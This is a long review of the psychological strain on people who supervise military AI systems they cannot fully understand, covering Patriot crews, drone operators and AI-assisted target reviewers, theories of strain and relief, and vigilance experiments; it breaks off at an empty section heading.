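# Psychological strain on people who supervise military AI they cannot follow

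## What the operators do, and what strain and opacity mean

Armed forces use software to sort radar tracks, steer drones and draw up lists of targets, and they assign people to supervise it. An operator is a person who supervises an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon, or who reviews the output of a decision-support system, which ranks, labels or recommends but leaves the decision to a person. Many operators cannot follow why the software produced a given output. They may monitor the software for a long shift or have seconds to act on an output, and somebody may die as a result. Military psychiatry, the ethics of war and human factors (the study of how people work with machines) all bear on whether and how this work harms operators, and whether militaries should design oversight jobs around their welfare.

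### Three jobs

Patriot is an American surface-to-air missile system. Three soldiers run a battery's control station from a shelter on the back of a five-ton truck. The three, a tactical control officer, a tactical control assistant and a communications specialist, assess each radar track to determine whether it is "engageable", according to U.S. Air Forces Central. The officer identifies the track and makes the engagement decision, and the assistant fires the missile, according to course slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004). Before the officer decides, the battery's software works out which tracks are hostile and threatening and in what order to engage them, and presents the result to the crew, according to the U.S. Army's *Field Manual No. 44-85*. Depending on the mode, the system then either fires automatically or waits for a command. The crew can override any automatic engagement. They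 may see nothing hostile for long stretches of a shift and then have only seconds to respond.

On a conventional armed drone, a pilot and a sensor operator control the aircraft from a ground station, sometimes on another continent. They may follow a building or a person by camera for hours, fire on orders, and keep watching the site afterwards. On newer drones, operators do less flying and more monitoring. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* describes the Altius drones made by the American contractor Anduril, which can recognise and track targets and coordinate as a swarm under one person's command. Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still makes the final decision to engage or abort once the drone has identified a possible target.

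An analyst reviews targets at a desk, working through a queue of vehicles, buildings and people nominated by a decision-support system such as Maven in the United States or Lavender in Israel. The analyst reads the information on the screen, may look at footage, and approves or rejects each target. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes such systems as drawing on image recognition from live sensor data and on signals from telephone calls, radio broadcasts, emails and social media posts. The pace can be very high. *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* (Homeland Security News Wire) reports that US Central Command claimed to have struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its 2026 operation against Iran, with help from AI-assisted systems. That averages about one target every 86 seconds across the whole force. The figure doesn't show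 how many reviewers shared the work, and planners may have prepared many of the targets beforehand.

Manuals, slides and company statements record how somebody designed a job. They are weak evidence of how a shift actually goes.

### In the loop and on the loop

An operator in the loop must approve each engagement, while an operator on the loop watches a system that acts unless the operator stops it. A Patriot crew can be in either position, depending on the mode, so the same people may have to act to launch a missile in the morning and act to prevent a launch in the afternoon.

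US policy uses different terms. *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), the Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapons, defines a weapon system as autonomous if, once activated, it "can select and engage targets" with no further action by an operator. This includes operator-supervised weapons, which a supervisor can override. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. According to Just Security, "in the loop" roughly corresponds to semi-autonomous weapons, and "on the loop" is closest to operator-supervised ones. Which term fits a weapon depends on procedure as much as on hardware. For example, Anduril has marketed the Altius as having an operator on the loop, while its chief executive's account puts the operator in the loop.

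Target reviewers fit this scheme badly. The Department of Defense applies the directive only to weapon systems, so software that just draws up a target list probably falls outside its rules, including those on what the operator's screen must show.

The directive requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a human in the loop. Horowitz (2025) complains in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that Pentagon officials and world leaders often cite this nonexistent requirement. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out before the 2023 revision that the phrase never appears in the department's policy. Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026) notes that the loop labels are not universally agreed legal classes.

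More operators may soon be on the loop. Bloomberg reporters reviewed American targeting doctrine that the Pentagon revised in April 2026. Their report, *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* (NDTV), describes a planned move from humans initiating actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The definitions may also change, because the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the department in June to update the directive within 90 days.

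Neither position guarantees control. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) lists four ways it can fail: the person may understand the system poorly, be unable to monitor every relevant step, be too slow, or defer to the machine out of habit. An operator can therefore be responsible for an engagement without having had much control over it.

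### Four sources of opacity

Opacity is the operator's inability to follow why the system reached its output, so it depends on the user as well as the machine. Wood and Rebera, following the researcher Jenna Burrell, distinguish systems that nobody can understand in principle from systems that a particular user cannot understand in practice. Dividing the causes more finely is helpful for an operator at work, because a remedy for one cause can be useless against another.

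The model itself may be impossible to interpret. A neural network trained on a large dataset derives part of its program from the data, and even its developers may be unable to tell how its inner layers relate to the task. Teaching the operator more about computing will not solve this. A military can choose a simpler model (Wood and Rebera regard systems built on explicit symbols as generally transparent, along with some small learned models), add a tool that offers partial explanations, or restrict where commanders use the system. Frequent retraining makes the problem worse because a new version may arrive within weeks, before anyone has finished reviewing the old one. The operator's sense of how the system behaves presumably becomes outdated just as quickly.

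In other cases the reasons exist but the display omits them. A program may hold the speed and altitude readings behind a classification and show the crew only a coloured symbol. Better interface design is the remedy in these cases. The Department of Defense already requires interfaces that are "readily understandable to trained operators" and give clear feedback on system status, and technology that is "explainable by relevant personnel". A system could meet these requirements without explaining its classifications to the operator. A soldier can know that the battery is in automatic mode and following six objects without knowing why it has labelled one of them a missile, and the "relevant personnel" may be engineers a thousand miles away. Projects may also fall short of the policy. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports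 a survey by the Government Accountability Office, the congressional watchdog, of officials on ten Pentagon AI projects. Four said that their project's requirements were not aligned with the department's tenets for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment. Ten projects out of more than 300 is a small sample, and some were at an early stage.

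Secrecy is a separate obstacle to understanding a system. Wood and colleagues warn that militaries classify many details of system design or publish them only in part, which leaves scholars to make educated guesses. They are writing about outside researchers, but an analyst could be in much the same position without the right clearance, or if the software came from a contractor that guards its methods. A better explanation tool would not help an operator who isn't allowed to see what it reveals, so the remedy is administrative: wider clearance, contract terms that force disclosure, or a vetted statement of the data sources and known error rates.

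Finally, the operator may have the reasons on the screen but no time to read them. Only changing the work itself helps, such as by adding reviewers, giving each one fewer cases, slowing the tempo, or having commanders settle rules before the engagement begins. Longer explanations would make the problem worse because the operator would have more to read in the same few seconds.

How much opacity matters depends on what else the operator can check. Wood and Rebera imagine a security service whose opaque software flags an unarmed person as a threat. A human reviews the video, sees no weapon, and takes no further action. The reviewer never learns why the software erred and does not need to. A Patriot crew can check less, because the radar that classifies the track also supplies much of what the crew knows about it. The same degree of opacity probably matters more for the crew than for a reviewer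 with good footage.

### Forms of strain

Strain here means any harm to the operator's mental state, from fatigue within a shift to lasting illness. Its forms differ in cause and duration, and a questionnaire that detects one may miss another.

Workload is the mental effort that a task demands at a given moment. It can be high without causing lasting harm, as when a crew under a mass missile attack works at its limit for ten minutes and recovers fully. Fatigue is the tiredness and loss of capacity that follow sustained effort or lost sleep, and rest normally reverses it. The vigilance decrement is the tendency to miss more rare signals as a watch goes on. It can appear when the operator has almost nothing to do, so it is a particular hazard of quiet work on the loop. Burnout is lasting exhaustion and detachment caused by working conditions, typically over months, and it can develop without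 any single terrible event.

A diagnosis of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) requires exposure to traumatic events, though watching them on a screen can qualify when the watching is part of the job. Moral injury is lasting guilt, shame or loss of trust after doing, failing to prevent or witnessing what one believes is wrong. *Conscientious Centaurs* (Alexander, 2025) sets out its two main definitions. Jonathan Shay, a psychiatrist who treated Vietnam veterans, defined it as "a betrayal of what's right" by someone with legitimate authority when the stakes are high. Brett Litz and colleagues emphasize the person's own acts, although their definition also includes failing to prevent, witnessing or learning about acts that violate deeply held moral beliefs.

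PTSD and moral injury can both involve guilt, shame and loss of trust. Alexander cites the clinical researchers Sonya Norman and Shira Maguen, who say that fear, constant alertness, a strong startle response and flashbacks point to PTSD, while sorrow, regret and alienation point to moral injury. Shay held that PTSD without complications rarely wrecks a veteran's life, whereas moral injury does. He based this judgement on long clinical practice, not a measured comparison.

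A reviewer in the tenth hour of a shift might approve a strike on a house that software has nominated as a weapons store, then learn from an assessment two days later that a family lived there. A high workload at the moment of approval may help explain the error, but it does not describe any injury to her. Fatigue may also have contributed, but she has slept it off by the time she hears the news. A vigilance decrement is possible if nearly all the nominations that day were sound, because the bad one was then a rare signal in a long series. Burnout could have dulled her attention for months beforehand, but this one strike did not cause it.

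Her distress after the news is a separate matter. If she watched the bodies come out of the rubble and now relives the scene and startles at noises, a clinician would consider PTSD. If she keeps returning to the fact that she pressed the button, her case fits moral injury as Litz and colleagues define it. It fits Shay's definition if she is angry at commanders who knew the software's error rate and kept it from her. The source of the opacity could matter here, because nobody is withholding an explanation when the network itself is uninterpretable. She may also grieve for some weeks and recover, which is not a disorder. A colleague who approved a correct strike may be in worse condition than she is, because harm to operators does not correspond to their mistakes.

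Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's output more readily than the same advice from a person. Neither is a form of strain. The reviewer may have felt calm while showing automation bias, and a colleague with algorithm aversion may wear himself out by rechecking everything.

### Direct evidence and comparisons

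Manuals, policy and reporting on systems in use describe the operators' jobs in outline. Surveys of serving drone crews provide direct evidence of distress, though mostly among crews who fly the aircraft themselves. Evidence on the effects of long monitoring, time pressure, explanations and machine advice on lethal decisions comes from experiments, whose participants do not carry the consequences of a real strike. Researchers have so far found burnout from supervising AI only in civilian workers. Alexander calls research on the moral and psychological effects of autonomous weapons on their users sparse, and his own argument is theoretical. No known study measures whether distress in serving operators varies with the opacity of their system, so any answer to the central question has to be inferred from this other evidence.

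## Theories that predict strain and theories that predict relief

Most of the theories relevant to these operators come from other kinds of work. One came from surveys of Swedish and American working men, another from process plants, and a third from a nuclear accident and an air crash. Only the arguments about moral injury are directly about soldiers. Researchers can use a theory to decide what to measure and to predict whether distress should rise or fall, but the theory is not evidence that any operator is in distress.

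The theories disagree most sharply about control. Some imply that operators suffer more as the machine takes over the decision, and others that they suffer less.

### High demands with little control

Karasek (1979), in *Job Demands, Job Decision Latitude, and Mental Strain*, tried to explain why hard jobs wear some people down and not others. In his model, demands such as a heavy workload or too little time put a worker into an energised state. Decision latitude, meaning authority over one's own tasks and the chance to use skill, lets the worker turn that energy into action. If latitude is low, the energy has no outlet and appears as mental strain. In the model's simplest form, strain equals demands minus latitude, so exhaustion and depression should be most common in jobs with high demands and low latitude. The model also predicts that workers will learn when both are high and gradually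 become passive when both are low.

Karasek tested this on national surveys of employed men in the United States and Sweden. He estimated that 43 percent of American men in the tenth of jobs with the most strain had severe symptoms of depression, compared with 17 percent in the tenth with the least. The Swedish figures were 30 and 11 percent. The Swedish survey returned to the same workers after six years, so he could also check whether people prone to depression ended up in worse jobs. Men whose jobs had become more demanding and less free tended to develop symptoms, while exhaustion and depression declined among men whose jobs had eased. Outside experts' ratings of the jobs gave much the same results as the workers' own ratings, so the whole pattern can't be explained by unhappy workers rating their jobs more harshly.

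A target reviewer who has a long queue and must let every nomination stand unless she can disprove it would have a high-strain job, while a Patriot crew on a quiet night would have a passive one. Karasek found no marked link between passive jobs and exhaustion or depression, though passive workers were more often dissatisfied. But the same crew may be under attack a minute later. The National Research Council noted in *Research Needs for Human Factors* (1983) that the workload of people who supervise automated systems swings from "light and boring" to extremely demanding, and that it is very hard to measure. A questionnaire about the average shift would give the crew a middling score that reflects neither extreme.

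Karasek admitted to "only moderate evidence" that demands and latitude interact rather than simply add up. More latitude should mean less strain in either case, and the formula "demands minus latitude" is itself a simple sum. The later evidence is a bigger problem, since a literature review, *Karasek's (1979) job demands-control model* (2010), describes most research on the model as inconsistent. The model also has limits that matter for soldiers. According to *Demand/Control Model* (2011), an entry in the International Labour Organization's Encyclopaedia, researchers developed it for chronic stressors that are "not initially life threatening". The entry adds that the model fails for top executives, because making decisions is the main demand of their work.

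Target reviewers may resemble those executives, since nearly all their work is making decisions. Giving a reviewer more decisions would raise both the demands on her and her latitude, so the model makes no clear prediction. In a rival theory from cognitive psychology, strain comes from information overload, so more decisions should mean more strain. Most field studies support Karasek's model over this theory, according to the ILO Encyclopaedia, although decisions can cause overload in laboratory tests. A fair test on reviewers would hold the number of nominations per hour constant and vary how freely they could reject a target or send it back for more intelligence.

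Opacity may not lower decision latitude. A reviewer using an opaque system may keep full formal authority to reject a target but have no grounds for using it. If she were asked whether she makes her own decisions, as Karasek's respondents were asked about their jobs, she could truthfully say yes. A survey of operators would need separate questions about whether they had the authority to refuse and whether they knew enough to do so.

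### Checking a machine that works faster

Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that engineers designing plants automate what they can and leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate, along with the job of watching for failures. But they install the computer because it decides faster than a person, weighs more factors and applies more exact criteria. The operator therefore cannot check in real time that the computer is following its rules, and can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task", because if human judgement was too poor to make the decisions, it is unclear how the operator should know which ones to accept.

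Operators' manual skills deteriorate without use, yet they usually have to take over when something has gone wrong and the work needs more skill than usual. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process is doing, but someone who takes over suddenly has had no such preparation. She considered monitoring an automated process one of the worst types of job, "very boring but very responsible", with no chance to keep up the abilities that the responsibility requires. At one plant she knew of, the operators switched the process to manual on the night shift unless managers were present.

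Bainbridge also cites a preliminary 1979 study by Ekkers and colleagues that correlated features of control systems with operators' own reports of their health. In her summary, which she says greatly simplifies the results, coherent information and a controllable process were associated with low stress and good health, while fast-changing processes were associated with high stress and poor health. Those features resemble opacity, control and time pressure, though incoherent readings from a chemical plant are not the same as an unexplained classification of a radar track. The correlations also don't show what caused what. Controllability was associated with better health whether the control was manual or came from adequate automation. This doesn't fit well with Karasek, because it suggests that operators may benefit from reliable control even when they aren't the ones exercising it.

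Bainbridge's argument predicts poor performance more directly than distress, because people can fail at a task without noticing. *Who is controlling whom?* (Christen, Burri and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which participants watched the beginning of simulated moon landings and predicted which would succeed. They correctly predicted the outcome of 68 percent of landings by a human expert and 58 percent of those by an AI system, but did not notice the difference when asked to estimate their own accuracy. An operator who is unaware of her limits has no reason to worry about them. Distress should appear once she learns of an error or understands that she could not have caught it. Training operators in how a system fails could therefore improve their performance but also make them more anxious about the job.

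The claim that nobody can check the machine in real time applies less to a reviewer with good footage than to a Patriot crew. Bainbridge recommended that when an operator has to follow a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should make them by methods and at a speed that a person can follow, even if that makes it less efficient. Researchers could test her view by giving two groups equally accurate systems, one that users can follow and one that they can't, and comparing the groups' stress.

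### Blame for the nearest human

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) argues that when a highly automated system fails, the nearest human takes the moral and legal blame, even if they had little control over what happened. This protects the technology, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

One of her main cases is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The automatic controls received a reading of the water level in the steam generator, but the control room had no direct indicator of it, so the operators had to infer the level from another tank, which stayed full throughout the accident. Thinking there was too much water, they shut off the emergency pumps, and over a third of the core melted. Less than two weeks later, the *Los Angeles Times*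 blamed the accident primarily on human error in a front-page headline. The presidential commission described systemic problems at the plant but also concluded that the accident would have been minor "except for human failures".

Something similar could happen to an operator who supervises a weapon. Christen and colleagues imagine an AI system that must bring down a terrorist's drone on its way to bomb a stadium. The system chooses to crash the drone in a park because its data show few people there. The human supervisor can veto the choice but is in a hurry and lets it stand. A kindergarten is holding its garden party in the park, and many children die. The public is likely to blame the supervisor, who could hardly have second-guessed the system. People in this position risk becoming what the paper calls "moral scapegoats".

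Christen and colleagues propose reversing the roles, so that the person chooses first and the AI system advises or intervenes if the choice looks like a mistake. The person who made a bad choice would then be responsible for it. This would make the blame fairer, but a supervisor who had chosen the park herself might well feel worse.

Neither paper measures operators' distress. Blame can cause strain only if operators expect or receive it, and also mind it. Three Mile Island attracted reporters and official inquiries, but many strikes are secret and the public never learns who approved them, so these operators may never be blamed. Others may fear blame throughout a deployment even if nothing goes wrong. One way to isolate the effect of blame would be to compare operators who were investigated for an error with operators who made similar errors and were not investigated.

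### Guilt for what the machine did

Operators can also blame themselves. In an interview for Task & Purpose, an American military news site, Jesse Kirkpatrick of George Mason University suggested that moral injury could arise from "nominal responsibility without genuine control" (Campbell, 2026, *Why moral injury could be a signature wound of the AI battlefield*). He reasoned that faster decisions with AI assistance could leave service members responsible for actions over which they felt they had little meaningful control. He cautioned that whether AI increases moral injury remains an open question, and called for research on how different systems affect their operators.

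In his formulation, distress comes from the gap between responsibility and control, not from losing control alone, so a military could narrow the gap by giving operators more control or by making them answer for less. The argument assumes that operators accept the responsibility the rules assign them. An operator who regards his approval as a formality may feel no guilt, even though he is nominally responsible and has no control. Experiments that measure how responsible people feel when they follow a machine's advice provide direct evidence about this assumption.

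Alexander, a US Navy chaplain, argues that operators can still feel guilty when they no longer control a weapon, because they become morally "enmeshed" with the machine. He draws on the French philosopher and sociologist Bruno Latour, who held that a person and a tool form a "collective" when they act together. In Latour's example, a chimpanzee and a stick together reach a banana. Alexander applies the idea to a Marine with a rifle, who can't control a bullet after firing it but still feels responsible for whom it hits. A company commander likewise feels responsible for what his Marines do when he isn't there. Alexander infers that an operator could feel the same about a weapon that chooses its own targets.

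He also cites soldiers' attachment to bomb-disposal robots in Iraq and Afghanistan. Some named the robots and mourned them with something like a funeral. Others asked technicians to repair a damaged robot without replacing its parts, so that it would remain the same robot. In rare cases, soldiers endangered themselves to protect a robot.

His last argument draws on moral luck, the idea that we sometimes judge people for things outside their control. Bernard Williams described a truck driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver should feel a regret that no bystander would feel, and we might think something was wrong with him if he did not. Alexander thinks the owner of a self-driving car would probably feel a similar regret if it killed a pedestrian while she was riding in it. Together, his arguments imply that an operator's distress after a wrongful killing should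 not fall much as control falls.

Alexander concedes that Latour's idea is not an "unassailable argument" for the operator's moral responsibility. It describes how people and tools act together, which doesn't imply that a person will feel guilty about the result. The evidence from robots is anecdotal, and those robots had bodies and protected the soldiers who grew fond of them. An analyst probably wouldn't become as attached to a target list. Victoria Groom and colleagues, whom Alexander quotes, also found that people can feel that a robot is part of themselves while they steer it, but respond to an autonomous robot much as they respond to another person. This weakens Alexander's case, because the feeling of being one with the machine should fade as the machine becomes more autonomous. He could instead appeal to the example of the company commander, who feels responsible for people he does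 not regard as part of himself.

Moral luck is his best argument because it doesn't depend on attachment or a theory of tools. But regret that passes is not moral injury. The driver was also at the wheel, while an operator who failed to stop an engagement is less directly involved in the death. The definition of moral injury by Litz and colleagues does cover that case, however.

Losing authority might harm operators even when nobody is wrongly killed. The ethicist Jai Galliott, whom Alexander quotes, suggests that operators could be "morally injured" if a system limits their ability to oversee killing in accordance with their own values. Experts at a workshop in Boston in June 2022 discussed the moral and psychological effects of having AI govern soldiers in military operations (Hereth, de Boisboissel and colleagues, 2025, *Horizon Scan of Emerging Issues at the Intersection of National Security*).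 Some feared that soldiers would become passive and alienated, and linked alienation to post-traumatic stress. Two participants pointed out that technology could also preserve soldiers' autonomy while they work alongside AI systems.

The worry came up in discussion at the workshop, which gathered opinions rather than measurements, and the group did not select it as one of the twelve most important issues. PTSD also requires a traumatic event, so alienation alone could not qualify. Alienation might affect how well a soldier copes with such an event, but a study would have to record exposure to the event and alienation separately.

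### Letting the machine bear the burden

Autonomous weapons might relieve strain because killing psychologically harms some of the people who do it. If a machine selects and attacks the target, no soldier has to do the killing, and fewer soldiers should feel guilty afterwards. The defence analyst Paul Scharre suggested in *Army of None* (2018) that fewer soldiers would "presumably" suffer moral injury if autonomous weapons bore the burden of killing. He thought this would be better if judged purely by its consequences. But he also held that someone should bear the moral burden of war, and that people who use algorithms as a moral crutch become weaker moral agents.

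If the relief is real, armed forces may have a duty to provide it. In *A Taste of Armageddon* (2022), Cappuccio, Galliott and Alnajjar ask whether armed forces are obliged to replace soldiers with machines to prevent moral injury, which they treat as a deterioration of character that a just society is committed to preventing. Alexander reads the paper as arguing that replacement is ethically imperative, though its abstract is more guarded. Autonomous weapons "could in principle" reduce the risk, but Cappuccio and colleagues also weigh the opposite danger of moral deskilling, the loss of moral skill through lack of practice, and find "problematic trade-offs" for military virtue.

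The relief argument depends on the machine replacing the person. It applies to an infantryman who stays at home because a robot went in his place. It does not apply to a target reviewer who approves 80 strikes in a shift, because she still authorises the killing even though software found the targets. The argument fits operators on the loop somewhat better. It fits best when nobody supervises individual engagements, but then there is no operator left to relieve, and somebody still has to send the weapon out. Alexander objects that Scharre overlooks soldiers who believe that letting a machine kill violates human dignity. Deploying the weapon might injure them psychologically, however accurately it performed.

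Scharre's claim is also about the number of soldiers who suffer, and that number can fall while the remaining operators suffer more. Hereth and colleagues mention that one person could control many drones, which would concentrate the burden of killing on very few people. Suppose, with invented figures, that one operator with a 50 percent risk of moral injury replaces ten who each had a 10 percent risk. The expected number of cases falls from one to 0.5, but the new operator's risk is five times as high as each of the ten had. A study that reported only the total for the whole force would show the fall in cases and miss the increase in individual risk.

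### Feeling little

Distance could also leave operators untroubled but cause harm elsewhere. On this view, which writers call moral distancing, the software and the screen separate operators from the people who die, so approving a target starts to feel like routine processing. The harm falls on people whom a more troubled operator might have spared, or on the armed forces as an institution. Güneysu (2026) predicts the institutional harm in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons and the Rise of Violence without Moral Restraints*. The argument is that soldiers acquire many military virtues by repetition on the job, so those virtues will decline over time if machines do the job.

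This resembles Bainbridge's point about manual skills, and her remedies may apply. She suggested letting plant operators run the process by hand briefly in each shift, or practise on a simulator. A military could likewise have reviewers assess some targets without seeing the software's recommendation. It is unknown whether that would preserve moral judgement as well as technical skill.

Physical distance does not reliably produce emotional distance. Kirkpatrick describes a "paradox of distance" in which a drone operator far from the battlefield may come to know a target intimately through a high-resolution camera. The operator might watch a man plant a bomb in the morning, buy milk in the afternoon and teach his children soccer in the evening, and later take part in killing him. *Drones, Risk and Moral Injury* similarly argues that drone operators, though in no physical danger, may be victims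 of their own violence. Emotional distance is more plausible for a reviewer who sees a name and a score for twenty seconds. The amount of detail on the screen probably matters more than the distance to the target.

Low distress may also be temporary. Alexander quotes the psychotherapist Edward Tick, who writes that troops who fight from afar may not come to terms with what they did until long after their service, if ever. A survey of serving operators would miss distress that emerges after they leave.

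Relief and distancing both predict that operators will report little distress, so a questionnaire on distress alone cannot distinguish them. Researchers would also need to measure how carefully operators review each target, for example by inserting known errors into a training queue. Low distress among operators who still catch the errors would suggest relief. If they approve the errors, distancing is one possible explanation, though fatigue or automation bias could produce the same result. Following the operators for some years after they leave would show whether their distress stays low.

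### Where the predictions differ

Several entries in the table are inferences, because few of these theories mention opacity by name. Each column changes one condition and holds the others constant. In practice the conditions often change together, since a system that gives an operator less time also gives her less opportunity to understand it and less control. A study that let all the conditions vary at once could not distinguish between most of these theories. Control is the most useful condition to vary first, because the theories of strain and relief make contradictory predictions about it.

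| Theory | Distress when opacity rises | Distress when control falls | Distress when time shrinks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand-control model | Rises if the operator can use less skill or judgement | Rises | Rises, most where control is low |
| Impossible monitoring task | Rises if the operator knows she cannot check the system | Rises, unless the automation is reliable | Rises |
| Moral crumple zone | Rises after a failure if the operator is blamed for an error she could not see | Rises after a failure if she still takes the blame | Rises after a failure if haste caused the error and she takes the blame |
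| Responsibility without control | Rises if opacity removes real control | Rises while responsibility stays the same | Rises if haste removes real control |
| Moral enmeshment | Little change after a wrongful killing | Little change after a wrongful killing | Little change after a wrongful killing |
| Relief | No clear prediction | Falls if the machine takes over the killing | Falls only if the machine takes over the decision |
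| Moral distancing | Falls at first, and may rise years later | Falls at first, and may rise years later | Falls at first, and may rise years later |

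## Experiments on long monitoring and on time pressure

Operators spend much of a shift waiting for something to happen and may then have to act quickly. Experimenters can impose either demand on volunteers while holding the rest of the task constant, which is impossible with a crew at war. Psychologists have studied long monitoring this way since the 1940s. They agree that people get worse at monitoring over time but disagree about why, and the evidence on whether monitoring distresses people varies with the task.

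### Mackworth's clock

During the Second World War, British aircrews hunted German submarines over the Bay of Biscay by watching a radar screen for small blips. They were well trained and had every reason to try hard, but they missed more blips as a flight went on. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why. According to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025), he examined the operators' working conditions and then imitated them in a laboratory. For two hours, observers watched a hand like a clock's move in regular steps against a plain white background and had to report its occasional double jumps.

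Warm's *Vigilance and Target Detection* (1993) reports that accuracy fell by about 10 percent in the first half hour and more slowly after that. Later researchers found this decline, called the vigilance decrement, in a wide range of tasks. It was typically complete after 20 to 35 minutes, with at least half of it in the first 15. Hemmerich and colleagues warn, however, that individuals seldom follow the average pattern. A rule that relieved every operator after half an hour would therefore relieve some too late and others unnecessarily.

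An observer may miss more signals because they have become worse at telling signals from harmless events, or because they now want more evidence before reporting a signal. Signal detection theory calls the first a drop in sensitivity and the second a stricter criterion. Researchers calculate sensitivity as d′ = z(H) − z(F), where H is the share of signals the observer reports, F is the share of harmless events the observer reports by mistake, and z converts each share into standard deviations on a normal curve.

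Suppose, with invented figures, that a target reviewer starts her shift by rejecting 80 percent of unsound nominations and 20 percent of sound ones. Three hours later, she rejects 60 percent of the unsound nominations and 8 percent of the sound ones. Her sensitivity has hardly changed (1.68 at first, 1.66 later), but she has become more reluctant to object and lets through twice as many unsound nominations.

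According to Warm's chapter, the decrement is often a shift in the criterion, perhaps because observers learn how rare the signals are. Sensitivity seems to fall only in very demanding tasks. Recent studies that Hemmerich and colleagues review also point to criterion shifts, along with momentary lapses of attention. Rest might not help a reviewer whose criterion has shifted, but practice with frequent signals might, since people who trained that way went on to detect more signals even after they had become rare.

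### Stress before and after a watch

In *Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful*, Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews (2008) argue that monitoring is mentally demanding, contrary to psychologists' long-held view that it is tedious but undemanding. They cite physiological measures, questionnaires, and ultrasound measurements of blood flow to the brain, which link the decline in performance during monitoring to changes in mental resources. From this evidence, they conclude that monitoring makes people less engaged and more distressed, and that both effects grow as the task becomes harder.

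Warm's chapter describes a 1971 experiment in which Marianne Frankenhaeuser and colleagues compared two three-hour tasks. One kept people busy with buttons, levers and pedals, while the other only required them to watch for increases in a target's brightness. Levels of the stress hormones adrenaline and noradrenaline rose during both. In another experiment, muscle tension increased over an hour of monitoring, and people prone to tension headaches developed them.

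Richard Thackray and colleagues asked volunteers to rate how they felt before and after watching a simulated air traffic control radar for an hour. Afterwards, the volunteers rated themselves as more bored, strained, irritated and tired, and less attentive. In a later study, reports of fatigue rose by 120 percent over a 40-minute watch.

*The Vigilance Decrement Reflects Limitations in Effortful Attention, Not Mindlessness* (Grier, Warm and colleagues, 2003) tested whether people miss signals because sustained effort tires them or because a repetitive task lets them stop thinking. Sixty-four students played factory inspectors for 50 minutes. Every three seconds a pattern of dots flashed on a screen for a fifth of a second, and in one pattern out of 20 a dot was slightly out of place. Half of the students pressed a key for the faulty patterns. The others pressed it for every good pattern and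 did nothing for the faulty ones, a routine other researchers had designed to encourage mindless responding.

Some of the students completed the Dundee Stress State Questionnaire before and after the watch. It measures three states: engagement (energy, motivation and concentration), distress (tension, unpleasant mood and a feeling of low control) and worry. The rest rated their workload on a scale from 0 to 100. If the routine had made people mindless, the key-pressers should have reported less effort and less stress than the other group, but Grier and colleagues found no such difference. Key-pressers and the other group both rated their workload near the top of the scale and finished more distressed and less engaged than the questionnaire's norms. Both also had more intrusive thoughts about their performance than before the watch, which is hard to reconcile with mindlessness.

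A comparison group sorted playing cards and finished with normal levels of distress, but they sorted for only four minutes. The comparison therefore cannot show whether monitoring distressed the other students or whether 50 minutes of any dull task would have done the same. The questionnaire also measures only how people feel at the time. Nobody checked whether the students still felt bad that evening, and feeling distressed at the end of an hour is much less serious than burnout.

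Better performance doesn't guarantee less stress, either. When Warm and his coworkers gave observers short puffs of peppermint-scented air, the observers detected more signals but found the task just as demanding and stressful as before. An armed force that judged a new display only by how many errors its operators caught could therefore miss the strain.

### Too much work or too little

According to the resource theory that Grier and Warm defend, attention is a limited supply that monitoring uses up faster than it recovers. On the rival view, monitoring gives people too little to do, so they grow bored and their attention drifts to their own thoughts. Studies of partly automated driving fit this second view. *Underload on the Road* describes one in which drivers became less engaged during a drive, especially if they used the automation.

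Stress can fall in these conditions. In *Brain mechanisms of automated conflict avoidance simulator supervision*, people supervised a simulator that avoided conflicts automatically. Their average boredom rating rose from 4.1 at the start of a session to 6.3 at the end, while their stress rating fell from 2.2 to 1.7. The drop was small and stress was low to begin with, but this is the opposite of what Grier and colleagues found.

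Early versions of the boredom view held that monotony lowers arousal. *Mapping between cognitive theories and psycho-physiological models of attention system performance* points out that they could not explain why people find monitoring tiring and stressful, so reports of effort counted strongly against them. Later versions, based on mindlessness and mind-wandering, can explain this, because bringing one's attention back to a dull screen presumably takes effort too. High workload scores are therefore compatible with both views.

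A better test is to vary how demanding the task is. *HD-tDCS mitigates the executive vigilance decrement only under high cognitive demands* explains that the resource theory predicts a steeper decline in performance when the task becomes more demanding, while the boredom view predicts one when it becomes less demanding. Researchers have observed both. Some now think that performance declines when demands are very low or very high and holds up best when they are moderate. The paper cites an experiment in which performance did not decline at all under an intermediate load, but adds that this result does not always replicate.

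Other theories do not assume that resources run out. In one, the supply stays constant but people gradually lose control over how they use it. *A vigilance decrement comes along with an executive control decrement* (2022) tested this theory and found that vigilance and executive control declined together, though the correlation was fairly small. In another theory, people keep weighing the task against whatever else they could be doing, and put in less effort when it no longer seems worthwhile.

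The dispute matters for operators because the remedies conflict, and a theory that fits one job may lead to the wrong remedy in another. A Patriot crew on a quiet night seems bored and might benefit from extra duties or practice runs. Extra duties would probably make things worse for a target reviewer with a full queue, who seems overloaded already.

### Supervising several unmanned vehicles

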